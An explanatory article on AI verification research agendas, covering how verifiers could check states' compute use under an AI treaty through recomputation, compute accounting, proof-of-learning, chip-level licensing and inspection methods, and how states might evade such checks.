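# Research agendas for AI verification and the organisations working on it

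## What AI verification checks and what a research agenda for it contains

AI verification aims to let one party check what another does with its AI hardware and models without trusting the other's word or seeing its secrets. The main use would be checking an agreement between rival states, such as the United States and China, that limits how either may develop or use AI. Regulators and auditors could apply the same tools to companies. The field dates from about 2020. It gained a wider audience in July 2026, when leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* by the hardware engineering firm Amodo.

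An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Training produces or changes a model, and inference runs a finished model to get outputs, such as answers to users' questions. Both need compute, the processing power of specialised chips, which people usually measure in operations or chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). A cluster is a group of these chips that one operator runs as a single system, and a workload is a job that runs on it.

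### Two parties, each with secrets

A claim is a specific, checkable statement about AI development or use. The prover makes the claim, and the verifier checks it and must allow for the possibility that the prover is lying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, took both terms from computer security. Under a treaty, the prover could be a government that answers for the companies on its territory, and the verifier could be a rival government or an outside body, as the International Atomic Energy Agency is for nuclear material. When two states check each other, each is both prover and verifier.

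Suppose a state declares that a cluster of 10,000 AI chips ran only inference for a month. In 30 days the cluster has 7.2 million chip-hours to spend. Baker and colleagues call compute use large-scale when it equals what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months, and 10,000 chips for one month is the same quantity as about 3,300 chips for three. So the cluster could have done something that a treaty would care about. Nor does the type of chip settle the matter: most chips that run AI models can also train them, according to MIRI's *Summary* of methods for checking AI agreements. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from powerful AI.)

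The word "only" makes the declaration hard to verify. A state can show that it has some AI capability by demonstrating it, but to show that it did no training, it must account for everything else the chips might have been doing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, treats this asymmetry as one of the basic difficulties of AI verification.

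The simplest check would be for the state to hand over all the month's records: weights, code, users' prompts and the model's answers. No state would agree to that, because a rival could copy the weights and run the model itself, and the records might expose military or intelligence work along with private data. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, a term from the study of arms control, where the problem has a long history. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* (2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. Inspections gave assurance but also openings for espionage. That was not the only dispute, but the treaty of that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive checking.

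The War on the Rocks article argues that even without access to the weights, a monitor who sees only chip counts, utilisation and network traffic could work out how fast a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work. With better analysis, the monitor may later learn more from stored data than either side expected when they agreed to the monitoring.

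The verifier also has information to keep secret. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives the example of a test for knowledge of biological weapons, which may itself contain such knowledge. A prover that knows the test in advance can also prepare a model to pass it.

Cryptography partly solves the problem of verifying AI systems without exposing confidential information. Both parties inspect a program, which then runs on data that neither shows the other and reveals only the result. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated such an exchange. Harack thinks the current technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but that it would be foolhardy to rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. How much a verifier can learn without also learning confidential information is therefore still an open engineering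 question, which much of the research aims to answer.

### Three questions about one cluster

AI verification checks whether a state's declared workloads, the computations it has reported to the verifier, are what the state says they are. The state keeps a log that records the model, inputs, outputs and chip-hours for each workload. A dishonest operator could record a training job as inference, so the verifier can draw a random sample of entries and rerun them on hardware that both sides trust. If the recorded model and inputs do not produce the recorded outputs, the entry is false. For this to work, the state must be unable to rewrite its log once it knows which entries the verifier has drawn. A cryptographic commitment prevents such rewriting. It is a short string that the state computes from its data and gives to the verifier when it logs the work. The string does not reveal the data,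 but it lets the verifier confirm later that the state has produced the same data.

Every entry in the log could be true while some jobs are missing from it. Because chip-hours are finite, the verifier can check for missing jobs by comparing the declared total with what the cluster could have done. If the declared jobs account for 6.84 million of the 7.2 million chip-hours, 360,000 remain, as much as 500 chips can do in the whole month. Whether that is tolerable depends on the agreement. The comparison also depends on how long each job really needed. If the state reports ten chip-hours for work that took eight, it frees a fifth of the declared time, and rerunning the job still gives the right outputs. A verifier must therefore know how efficiently the work could have run, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved problems. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International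 Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also cautions that showing that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation is not trivial.

AI verification includes checking for undeclared clusters. Logs and sensors at known sites cannot show whether such clusters exist, so the evidence has to come from records of chip production and sales, satellite images, intelligence, or employees who report what they have seen.

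Progress on one question does not make up for failure on another, because a state that means to cheat will choose the route on which it is least likely to get caught. If the verifier would detect a false log entry with 95 per cent probability, an omitted job with 90 per cent and a hidden cluster with 20 per cent (invented figures), the state will build a hidden cluster, and the whole system will have about a 20 per cent chance of catching it. Baker and colleagues reason this way, but note that a state might also spread small violations over several routes. They divide the task into four subgoals, adding the question of whether honestly declared work obeys the rules.

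Research papers often address only part of the problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, concerns undeclared work on a known cluster and explicitly excludes hidden hardware and the question of which workloads an agreement should permit.

The table gives the main methods in the literature and what each could contribute to checking the month of inference.

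| Method | Meaning | Use in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Running a sample of declared work again and comparing the results with those on record | Exposes log entries that do not describe the real job |
| Compute accounting | Checking that declared workloads add up to all the computing a known cluster could have done | Limits how much training the log could omit |
| Network tap | A device that copies or records the data passing along a network cable | Gives the verifier a record to set against the log |
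| Side channel | A physical trace of computation, such as power draw, that reveals something about the work | May distinguish training from inference without access to the code |
| Hardware-enabled mechanism | A feature in or attached to an AI chip that reports on, or limits, how the chip is used | Could report training, or block it |
| Confidential computing and attestation | Running code in a protected part of a chip, which signs a statement of what code it is running | Could certify that the chips ran an agreed inference program |
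| Zero-knowledge proof | A cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing beyond that | Could tie an output to a particular model while the weights stay secret |
| Proof of memory erasure | A test that a device's memory now holds nothing undeclared, because other data has overwritten it | Could show that no half-trained model sits in the chips' memory |
| National technical means | A state's own methods of watching others from outside, such as satellites and intelligence | Helps in the search for undeclared clusters |

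### Why the checks start with computing hardware

Nearly all of these methods attach to chips or to the buildings that house them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief that this panel of independent scientists issued in June 2025, gives five reasons for starting there:

- Compute is necessary. The amount that goes into training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, has doubled roughly every six months for a decade.
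- It is detectable, since large-scale AI work needs large physical installations.
- It is excludable: an owner can keep others away from a chip, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.
- It is quantifiable, in operations per second, memory or connections between devices.
- It is concentrated in few hands. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

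*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) had already made much the same case, mainly by comparing computing power with data and algorithms, the other technical inputs to AI. Ten thousand chips occupy a building and draw power that an outsider can estimate, and someone had to make and sell them, while a training algorithm fits on a memory stick.

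The reasoning is weaker when a verifier tries to infer what an AI system can do from the amount of computing used. As algorithms improve, the same chips yield more capable models, so a state could stay within a compute limit and still produce what the limit was meant to prevent. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit will work indefinitely, and see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems while others prepare defences. Sastry and colleagues add that some specialised models may be dangerous even though they need little compute. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt to AI progress would have to cover algorithms and data too, which means checking research as well as machines.

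The location of computing capacity also complicates verification. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers can spread the training of a large model over many data centres with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to reach small sites as well as large ones. The Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers can also rent capacity in another jurisdiction.

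The running example, "only inference", is less reassuring than it used to be. Reinforcement learning, a common form of training, uses inference to produce a great many attempts at a task before a further step adjusts the model's weights. A finished model can also do harm, or carry out AI research, without further training. One of Amodo's sample claims is therefore more specific: that the model running on given hardware, for example for a company's internal AI research, is a particular model that has passed agreed tests.

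Compute is still the most practical place to begin, since data, algorithms and people are harder to count. But a successful check of a cluster would establish only that no large training run took place there, and the state could still have a dangerous model.

The experts whose estimates the Board reports disagreed widely about whether hardware can give even that much assurance between states. Some expected production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it impossible.

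### Other things people call verification

Capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone make a weapon. Verification may call for such a test, but the verifier must first establish other facts, such as whether the model being tested is the one in use. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier with a perfect set of tests could still be unable to run them confidentially, or could be unaware of a hidden model that needs testing.

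Formal verification is a branch of computer science that uses mathematical proofs to show that a program meets its specification. Such a proof could show that the software in a monitoring device does what both sides agreed, but not that a cluster ran the software its owner declared. Formal verification does overlap with AI verification. The research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety included it alongside recomputation and confidential computing at a May 2026 workshop on evidence for outside parties, the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

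In Singapore, "verification" usually refers to testing. AI Verify is a toolkit companies use to assess their own AI systems against principles such as fairness and transparency, and it is designed for companies that want an honest answer. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on verification in the engineering sense, "assessing if the system works as specified". Neither addresses how to check a rival that may be hiding a computing cluster.

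### The parts of a research agenda

A research agenda lists what a field needs to learn or build, and preferably in what order. Agendas for AI verification differ a lot in form, but a reader can compare them by looking for the same five parts in each.

A research agenda starts with the claims to be verified, because they determine how much evidence is enough. Verifying that a cluster did no large-scale training might require only an account of its chip-hours and some outside measurements. To confirm that the cluster ran only the approved model, a verifier must identify the weights, and even a small change to them would matter. Amodo says it needs guidance from companies and governments on which claims to prioritise.

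Research agendas also differ in the adversary they assume. Harack and colleagues plan for a covert adversary, the cryptographic term for a prover that cheats wherever it expects to avoid detection. They also assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work which a treaty may have to cover. MIRI notes that some tools built for that setting would be excessive for domestic regulation, since companies tend to be less willing than rival states to break the law. Two agendas can both recommend a network tap but require very different devices, if one is written with a careless company in mind and the other with a state that can open the device and alter its circuits.

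An agenda's mechanisms are the methods it proposes for checking the claims. It matters whether a mechanism already exists, needs engineering or is still an idea. Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking restrictions on AI research alone, from search warrants to reviews of training code, and warns that some are not ready for use and others may prove undesirable.

Unsolved problems in a research agenda are most useful when someone outside the project could tell whether a proposed solution works. For example, Baker and colleagues ask how to use the data that chips in a cluster exchange to verify that the cluster executed only a claimed workload. One team can build a system to do this, and another can try to fool it. A broad goal such as "improve data centre security" gives researchers little guidance.

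A research agenda's priorities cover what to do first and who should pay for it, and they depend on how soon an agreement might need the tools. The Scientific Advisory Board expected it to take a few years to develop sophisticated checks inside chips and get them into enough of the world's hardware, so it proposed starting with self-reporting and cryptographic records that are hard to falsify.

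## 2020 to 2023: the first agendas

Miles Brundage and colleagues set out the field's first broad agenda in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which grew out of a workshop in April 2019. By then more than 80 AI organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to check whether the organisations followed them. The co-authors wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence could make more or less likely, even if it could not settle them.

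"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) deals mainly with companies under commercial pressure, a milder adversary than the governments with hidden data centres considered in later work. A user might want to know whether a translation service keeps sensitive documents private, or a regulator might want to trace what led to a driverless car's accident. The report also anticipates the problem of verifying a treaty, since a developer might want to verify that its competitors are following best practice and not skimping on safety to get ahead.

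Brundage and colleagues sorted their mechanisms into institutions, software and hardware. Institutional mechanisms concern the incentives of the people who develop AI, software mechanisms concern the properties of a particular system, and hardware mechanisms concern the machines that run it. Each of the ten recommendations addresses a specific obstacle.

| Group | Mechanism | Recommendation | Obstacle |
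|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party auditing | A coalition should set up a task force on how to conduct and fund audits | Outsiders cannot see how a company develops its systems |
| Institutions | Red teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) | Developers should run exercises and share their methods | Developers overlook risks that an attacker would look for |
| Institutions | Bias and safety bounties | Developers should try paying outsiders who report flaws | Outsiders have little reason to search |
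| Institutions | Incident sharing | Developers should share more about cases of harm or near-harm | A company that reports alone bears the bad publicity alone |
| Software | Audit trails | Standards bodies should work out logging requirements for safety-critical AI | AI systems lack traceable logs of their design and operation |
| Software | Interpretability (research into how a model works inside) | Developers and funders should support it, with a focus on audits | Claims about a "black box" are hard to check |
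| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Developers should share tools and measure them against common standards | Standards are missing, and few developers have the skills |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Industry and academia should develop security features for AI chips, or agree how to use existing ones | Specialised AI chips lacked the protected areas of ordinary chips |
| Hardware | Compute measurement | At least one AI company should account in great detail for the compute behind one project | No standard way of counting exists |
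| Hardware | Compute for academics | Governments should fund much more of it | Academics cannot afford to test industry's claims |

The recommendation on compute measurement contains an early version of compute accounting. The co-authors wrote that an auditor might notice that a company has more computing power than it reported using on a project, and so uncover unreported work.

### What happened to the software and hardware items

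The model for the proposed audit trail was an aircraft's flight recorder. In 2020, AI had no equivalent of the standards that specify which records nuclear power companies must keep. The EU AI Act of 2024 will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. Such logs should help an investigator reconstruct an accident, but they are weaker evidence against an operator who is willing to falsify them.

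Interpretability has grown into a large research field. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that they had identified millions of features in one of the company's commercial models, many of which matched recognisable concepts. But these methods need access to the model's internals, which a state would not give a rival, and the main methods of AI verification do not depend on them. Brundage and colleagues also warned that interpretability tools could create unjustified trust by offering clear explanations where none exist.

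Of the software items, privacy-preserving machine learning has come closest to something a verifier could use. It includes federated learning, which trains a model while the data stays on its owners' devices; differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to hide any one person's contribution; and encrypted computation, which works on data without decrypting it. OpenMined, one of the open-source groups that the co-authors asked developers to support, later demonstrated the confidential exchange with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic.

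The starting point for secure hardware was the secure enclave, the protected part of a chip that confidential computing uses. The paper cited a test in which researchers trained a small image-recognition model inside an enclave on an ordinary processor. Each pass through the data took 12.9 minutes, compared with 12.3 outside the enclave, and the finished model's accuracy was 90.8 per cent, compared with 92.4. Nvidia has since built similar protection into its data-centre chips, beginning with the H100.

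Compute measurement now has legal consequences, but it has not become much more reliable. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order of October 2023 also required reports on training above a threshold, until another order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that these rules rely on companies' own figures. Neither the EU, the United States nor the United Kingdom has an independent technical way to check whether a figure is accurate or a company has left out a training run.

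Cloud companies have better data. They record chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing and maintenance, and Ansari considers those records usable now. But each provider's records cover only its own machines, so no complete record exists when a developer splits a job between providers or runs it on its own chips. A meter inside the chip could help, but the literature Ansari reviewed describes no working prototype.

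In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of a National AI Research Resource, which has given academics some access to compute. The pilot serves research in general, whereas the 2020 recommendation was meant to let people with no financial stake test companies' claims about their largest systems.

The co-authors thought that verifiable claims would not be enough to make developers behave responsibly. Narrow claims are easier to verify than general ones, but the public mostly cares about general ones, such as whether a system is safe. Someone also has to demand the evidence, and people harmed by a false claim may lack the power to do anything about it. The co-authors were also unsure which claims mattered most, and anyone building a complete system for checking developers would first have to choose a claim to verify.

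### A system for catching one large training run

Yonadav Shavit chose one in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). (Chinchilla is a language model that the AI company DeepMind announced in 2022.) The claim is that nobody has used a large quantity of specialised AI chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. Shavit designed the system both for governments that regulate companies at home and for states that check each other. It works as follows:

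1. Every AI chip's firmware, the low-level software built into it, occasionally logs a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory. The log can hold a cryptographic commitment in place of the weights themselves.
2. The verifier keeps track of who owns the chips, starting from the few factories that make them, so that nobody can quietly build up a large untracked stock.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from each owner's stock and retrieve the snapshots.
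4. For each snapshot, the developer supplies the matching training transcript. This is a record of the training run that includes the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way.
5. The verifier replays segments of the transcript to see whether the recorded training really leads to the recorded weights.
6. Once the verifier knows where the weights came from, it examines whether that training run complied with the rules.

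The snapshots can be infrequent because a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and each chip has to hold part of the model while it works. A snapshot does not by itself prove that anyone broke a rule, but the developer has to account for it with a valid transcript. This divides the difficult task of showing that no forbidden training took place into smaller ones, each about one set of weights on one chip.

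The scheme does not cover consumer devices, so it would miss a training run spread over many gaming computers. It also covers only training. Recomputation of inference, which became practical to test in 2026, checks a model's answers in a similar way, by replaying recorded work.

### Replaying a training run

The replay in Shavit's scheme draws on proof-of-learning, a technique Jia and colleagues introduced in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They wanted a model's trainer to be able to show that they had done the training, for instance in a dispute with someone who had copied the model. The trainer keeps a record of the weights at successive points in training, the data points used to get from one to the next, cryptographic signatures of those data points, and further information such as the model's architecture and training settings. Jia and colleagues wanted checking this record to take less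 computation than producing it, and to work even when the verifier's hardware differs from the trainer's.

To check a segment, the verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the recorded training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two will rarely match exactly. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and the small differences build up over many steps. The verifier therefore accepts any result within a distance δ of the recorded weights. That distance has to satisfy

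ε < δ ≪ d,

where ε is the error that an honest replay produces and d is the typical distance between the results of separate training runs with different random choices. If δ is below ε, the verifier will reject honest records. If it is close to d, a record of some other run might pass.

Because of this tolerance, a forger can try to construct checkpoints and data that pass the distance test even though no genuine training connects them. The original scheme also saves effort by replaying only the largest changes in the weights, so a forger who knows this can avoid replay by keeping the false steps small. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) concluded that the scheme was not secure.

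An arms-control verifier also faces a different kind of cheat from the thief who claims somebody else's model to avoid the cost of training. A state that breaks an agreement has paid for the training and wants to pass it off as something else, perhaps by leaving forbidden data out of the transcript. Shavit therefore asked for a new variant of proof-of-learning that would show which training run produced the weights.

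*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) followed within months and combined several checks. The verifier first lists suspicious segments of the transcript, such as one where the weights moved unusually far compared with neighbouring segments. It then adds segments chosen at random from the whole run. These show what normal training looks like and guard against a developer who has secretly added data to every segment so that none stands out. Finally, the verifier repeats the training for each listed segment and checks that the resulting weights are close enough to the reported ones.

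The paper reports that this protocol catches every attack then in the proof-of-learning literature. That is encouraging, but academic teams developed those attacks while the technique was young, and a state could spend far more on inventing others. In 2026, Ansari still placed cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms a treaty would need.

Shavit left other researchers several problems besides the transcript. The logging firmware must resist tampering by the chip's owner, who has physical possession of the chip, and an inspector must be able to tell whether someone has switched the logging off. The two sides need a way to replay training without exposing the developer's data or methods, which in practice requires computers that both trust. The verifier also needs a reliable register of chips and their owners. These tasks are much more specific than the 2020 recommendations,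 and a research team could work on any of them without waiting for the rest.

### How many checks are enough

Inspectors cannot examine every chip or replay every segment, so the scheme relies on random samples. Suppose that a fraction f of all records is false. A record drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − f. If the verifier draws n records independently, all of them are sound with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, and the chance of catching at least one false record is

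1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 1 per cent and n = 300, the chance of missing every false record is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so the verifier has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 300 checks work about as well on a million records as on ten thousand, provided 1 per cent are false in each. Rarer violations take more checks to find. If only 0.1 per cent of records are false, 300 checks have about a 26 per cent chance of catching at least one, and the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance.

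The formula assumes that the verifier chooses records at random and that the prover cannot predict the choice or change the records after learning it. It also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If checks expose only half of the false records examined, the chance of detection falls from 95 per cent to 78 per cent. Complete records matter even more, because no number of checks will find work that the prover has kept out of them. Shavit's scheme therefore needs firmware that logs automatically and a register that covers every chip.

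Replay can also wrongly reject sound records. If it does so 1 per cent of the time, 300 checks of sound records have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one false accusation against an honest developer. Between rival states, a false accusation could do as much damage as a missed violation. Setting δ well therefore means limiting false accusations as well as catching forgers, and the two sides would need an agreed procedure for re-examining a record that fails.

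In Shavit's scheme, the verifier inspects a random sample of chips. Shavit calculated that to detect a training run of 10²⁵ operations among 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to check 771 chips a year, fewer than one in a hundred. As a rough comparison, if about 390 chips held incriminating snapshots, the simple formula gives a 95 per cent chance that 771 random checks would find at least one of them. A bigger run takes fewer checks to find because it leaves traces on more chips, or for longer.

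Shavit also estimated that such inspections would need about 232 people, compared with 280 inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If that is right, staffing is not the obstacle. However, the estimate assumes that the logging and the transcripts work, and neither worked in 2023.

### What carries over from nuclear inspection

The IAEA was an obvious comparison because its inspectors also deal with a physical input that few countries can produce, in facilities whose owners have secrets to protect. In 2023 Mauricio Baker, later lead author on RAND's 2025 working paper on AI agreements, studied the record of nuclear arms control to see how hard it would be to verify an agreement on AI. He focused on AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that states had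 already managed in nuclear arms control.

Baker's optimism depends on considerable preparation by both engineers and governments. Engineers would have to develop hardware checks that protect secrets, withstand tampering and do not cost too much. Governments would have to set up an initial inspection system, even one with gaps, so that they already had the legal powers and precedents when they wanted to close those gaps quickly. Shavit's list of unsolved problems shows that much of the engineering remained to be done.

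Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked at the agency's working methods in more detail. She took 24 tools that its safeguards department uses to judge whether a state is diverting nuclear technology to weapons, looked for an AI counterpart to each and assessed how feasible it would be. Her criteria were technical difficulty, the need for cooperation between states, political interest and the time required. She describes three cases at length:

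- The IAEA's Open Source Information System collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and tags them automatically. Analysts then confirm or discard each item, which takes them between five minutes and an hour a day. Krawec rates an AI version as highly feasible, since independent researchers could build one from public material without anyone's permission.
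- Under the Voluntary Reporting Scheme, states tell the agency more than they have to, such as details of uranium ore exports, or they report more often. AI companies could add incident reports, red-teaming results or summaries of their compute use to the system cards they already publish about their models. Krawec rates this as moderately feasible because it depends on the companies' goodwill.
- A Physical Inventory Listing itemises all the nuclear material at a facility. The AI counterpart would be a confidential list of the chips, processors, memory, networking and cooling equipment in a data centre. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now, because it needs a central body with the power to demand the list.

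The ratings mostly reflect how much consent each tool requires, and the tools rated easy are the least useful against a determined cheat. A public database could help someone notice an undeclared data centre, but it would contain little about what the chips inside were doing. The inventory is the closest to compute accounting. The IAEA uses inventory listings to calculate a material balance, which compares what a state has declared with what inspectors have measured to show whether anything is missing.

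Many policy experts reject the idea of an "IAEA for AI". They object that the technology is too different, that rules would be hard to enforce, and that states play a different role, since private companies develop most advanced AI. Krawec replies that these objections concern the agency as an institution. She takes no side on whether AI should have such a body, but argues that individual IAEA tools can be useful without one, and that several of them, such as open-source analysis and voluntary reporting, do not involve measuring radioactive material. She also recommends copying the agency's practice of checking states' reports against what inspectors collect and what is publicly known.

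Her reply works for the tools that need no central authority, but it leaves most of the technical objection unanswered for the others. If a state diverts uranium to a weapon, the uranium is missing from the stock, and a material balance can reveal the loss. A chip used for a month of forbidden training is still in its rack afterwards and looks the same as before. An inventory of chips therefore has to come with evidence of what the chips did, which Shavit's snapshots were meant to provide.

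Drawing on a lesson from the IAEA, Ansari argues that hardware for checking a treaty need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves signs that an inspector can find. This standard is easier for chip designers to meet, but it works only if inspectors get to examine the chips.

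## 2024: lists of methods and proposals to build checks into chips

Shavit's scheme needed inspectors in every large data centre and a register of every chip. A state intent on cheating could refuse the inspectors and keep chips off the register, so in 2024 researchers compared a wider range of methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods for detecting training runs and data centres that an agreement forbids, and sorts them by the cooperation each requires.

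National technical means, a term from US-Soviet arms control, don't require the suspected state's cooperation, because another state applies them from outside. Access-dependent methods work only if the suspected state admits inspectors. Hardware-dependent methods require the countries that make advanced chips to agree on how to design those chips.

| Group | Method | What the verifier looks for | How a state might evade it |
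|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing | Buildings, cooling units and heat in satellite or aerial images | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
| National technical means | Whistleblowers | Reports from employees, contractors or local residents | Impose secrecy and keep the organisation small |
| National technical means | Energy monitoring | Electricity use that suggests a large group of chips | Put the data centre inside a power plant |
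| National technical means | Customs data analysis | Unexplained imports of chips and other parts | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
| National technical means | Financial intelligence | Large or unusual purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Access-dependent | Data centre inspections | Chip identifiers, activity logs and signs of tampering | Hide hardware or doctor the logs |
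| Access-dependent | Chip factory inspections | The number and type of chips produced | Conceal some of the production |
| Access-dependent | AI developer inspections | Code, training records and what staff say in interviews | Conceal code, or use an organisation that is not registered as a developer |
| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking | Chips that have left their declared site | Alter the chip or fake its location |
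| Hardware-dependent | Chip-based reporting | Automatic notices of forbidden use | Alter the firmware, or spread the training over many sites |

### Looking for an undeclared data centre

A state hiding a data centre with 100,000 AI chips would need 140 megawatts day and night, on the rough assumption that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking. Nearly all of that power leaves the building as heat. The state must also obtain the chips, construct the building and hire staff.

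The first evidence may come from chip purchases. Customs officials could notice a region importing far more chips than its declared data centres need, and banks could report unusual payments to chip makers. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing the two sets of records. These records would help little against a country that makes its own chips. Inspectors would have to visit its factories, where the floor area or the number of lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon) limits output.

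Commercial satellites can show details smaller than a metre, which may be enough to identify specialised cooling equipment. Infrared images can reveal the heat from a data centre that looks like something else. A data centre's electricity use also roughly indicates how much computing it does, although Wasil and colleagues think such estimates may reveal only large violations. Ansari found no published figures on how often a verifier would mistake other heavy computing for AI training. Smaller training runs would not show up. Training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used an average of about 150 kilowatts, or about a thousandth of the hidden site's load.

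Employees may know about activities that satellite images don't show, so Wasil and colleagues suggest financial rewards for reports about AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues also propose regular in-person interviews, because a state could stop its employees from contacting a foreign verifier. But interviewers can only ask to meet the staff of organisations they know about, so interviews would not reach the staff of a secret data centre.

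Wasil and colleagues expect each method to cover gaps in the others. If each of the five outside methods had a 30 per cent chance of finding the site (an invented figure) and they worked independently, the chance that at least one found it would be 83 per cent. But one trick can defeat several methods. Heat and heavy electrical equipment look normal inside a power plant. If hiding the site there defeated both remote sensing and energy monitoring, the chance would fall to 66 per cent. Dividing the chips among many small sites could have a similar effect.

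Outside evidence may also be hard to use in public, because intelligence agencies often keep their sources secret. An inspection could settle the matter. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member demand an inspection of another at short notice, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. Wasil and colleagues suggest the same kind of inspection for data centres. The host also has to let the inspectors in, and any delay gives it time to remove the evidence.

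### From methods to research questions

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024), written for technical researchers and their funders, presented verification as one of six kinds of technical work that AI governance needs. It divided verification into questions about data, compute, models and deployed systems. The paper counted finding out what data a model was trained on as assessment, and confirming or refuting a claim that it was trained on a particular dataset as verification.

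On compute, they ask how an outsider can establish a chip's location, whether the protected area of a chip can prove the chip's identity and what data it is processing, and what a verifier could do without such an area. They also ask how to run the checks across a large cluster without slowing it too much, and how to design these tools so that nobody can use them for needless surveillance.

Some questions come with a possible starting point. For example, to check that an owner still has a large group of chips in one place, a verifier could set a computing problem that only the whole group, working together, could finish by the deadline. An owner who had sold some of the chips might still pass by borrowing others for the test, so the verifier would also need chip identities that are hard to fake, which is another problem on the list.

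A chip could sign a cryptographic commitment to a workload's inputs and outputs, which would let the owner keep both secret. Reuel and colleagues noted that existing chips lacked the firmware for this. They did not claim that every problem in their catalogue had a solution.

### Licences, meters and fixed groups of chips

Export controls gave the United States a more immediate reason to put such functions into chips. Since 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but officials have no reliable way to tell where a chip is once it has left the country. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called for security features on the chips themselves. It argued that export controls have to be far-reaching to work on their own, which hurts American chip companies and encourages other countries to do without their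 chips.

One such feature is a licence that a chip needs to keep working. Knight (2024) reported in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* that a government or an international regulator could renew the licence periodically, or refuse to renew it and so cut off access to training. CNAS worked with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation whose summary of *Secure, Governable Chips* recommends advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to purchase a product once it exists, to give manufacturers a reason to build better security.

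Later in 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND developed two designs in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also covers both designs. It grew out of an August 2024 workshop for specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

RAND's first design, offline licensing, uses a licence file that permits a set amount of computing. A meter in the chip counts down this allowance, for example in clock cycles, and when it runs out, the chip slows to 1 per cent of its normal performance. The issuer signs each licence cryptographically to prevent forgery, and the licence includes its chip's number so that it cannot unlock other chips. Each licence also has a serial number, and the chip rejects any licence with a lower number than the last one it accepted, so an owner cannot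 reuse old licences. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its chips, but a state that wanted to escape a treaty would put far more effort into defeating the licensing system than Intel's customers do.

RAND's second design, the fixed set, limits how many chips can work together. Chips within an authorised group exchange data at full speed, but their connections to anything outside are slow. This is meant to hinder the training of large models, which normally takes thousands of chips in constant communication. US officials asked for comments on a similar proposal that would limit connections outside the group to one gigabyte per second.

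Newer training methods need much less communication. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines on different continents. The machines that trained one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At two bytes per weight, an update to a 10-billion-weight model is 20 gigabytes, which a connection at the proposed limit could carry in 20 seconds, less than 1 per cent of the time between synchronisations. Nobody yet knows whether these methods can keep up with the most advanced training, but they have weakened the case for fixed sets.

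### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

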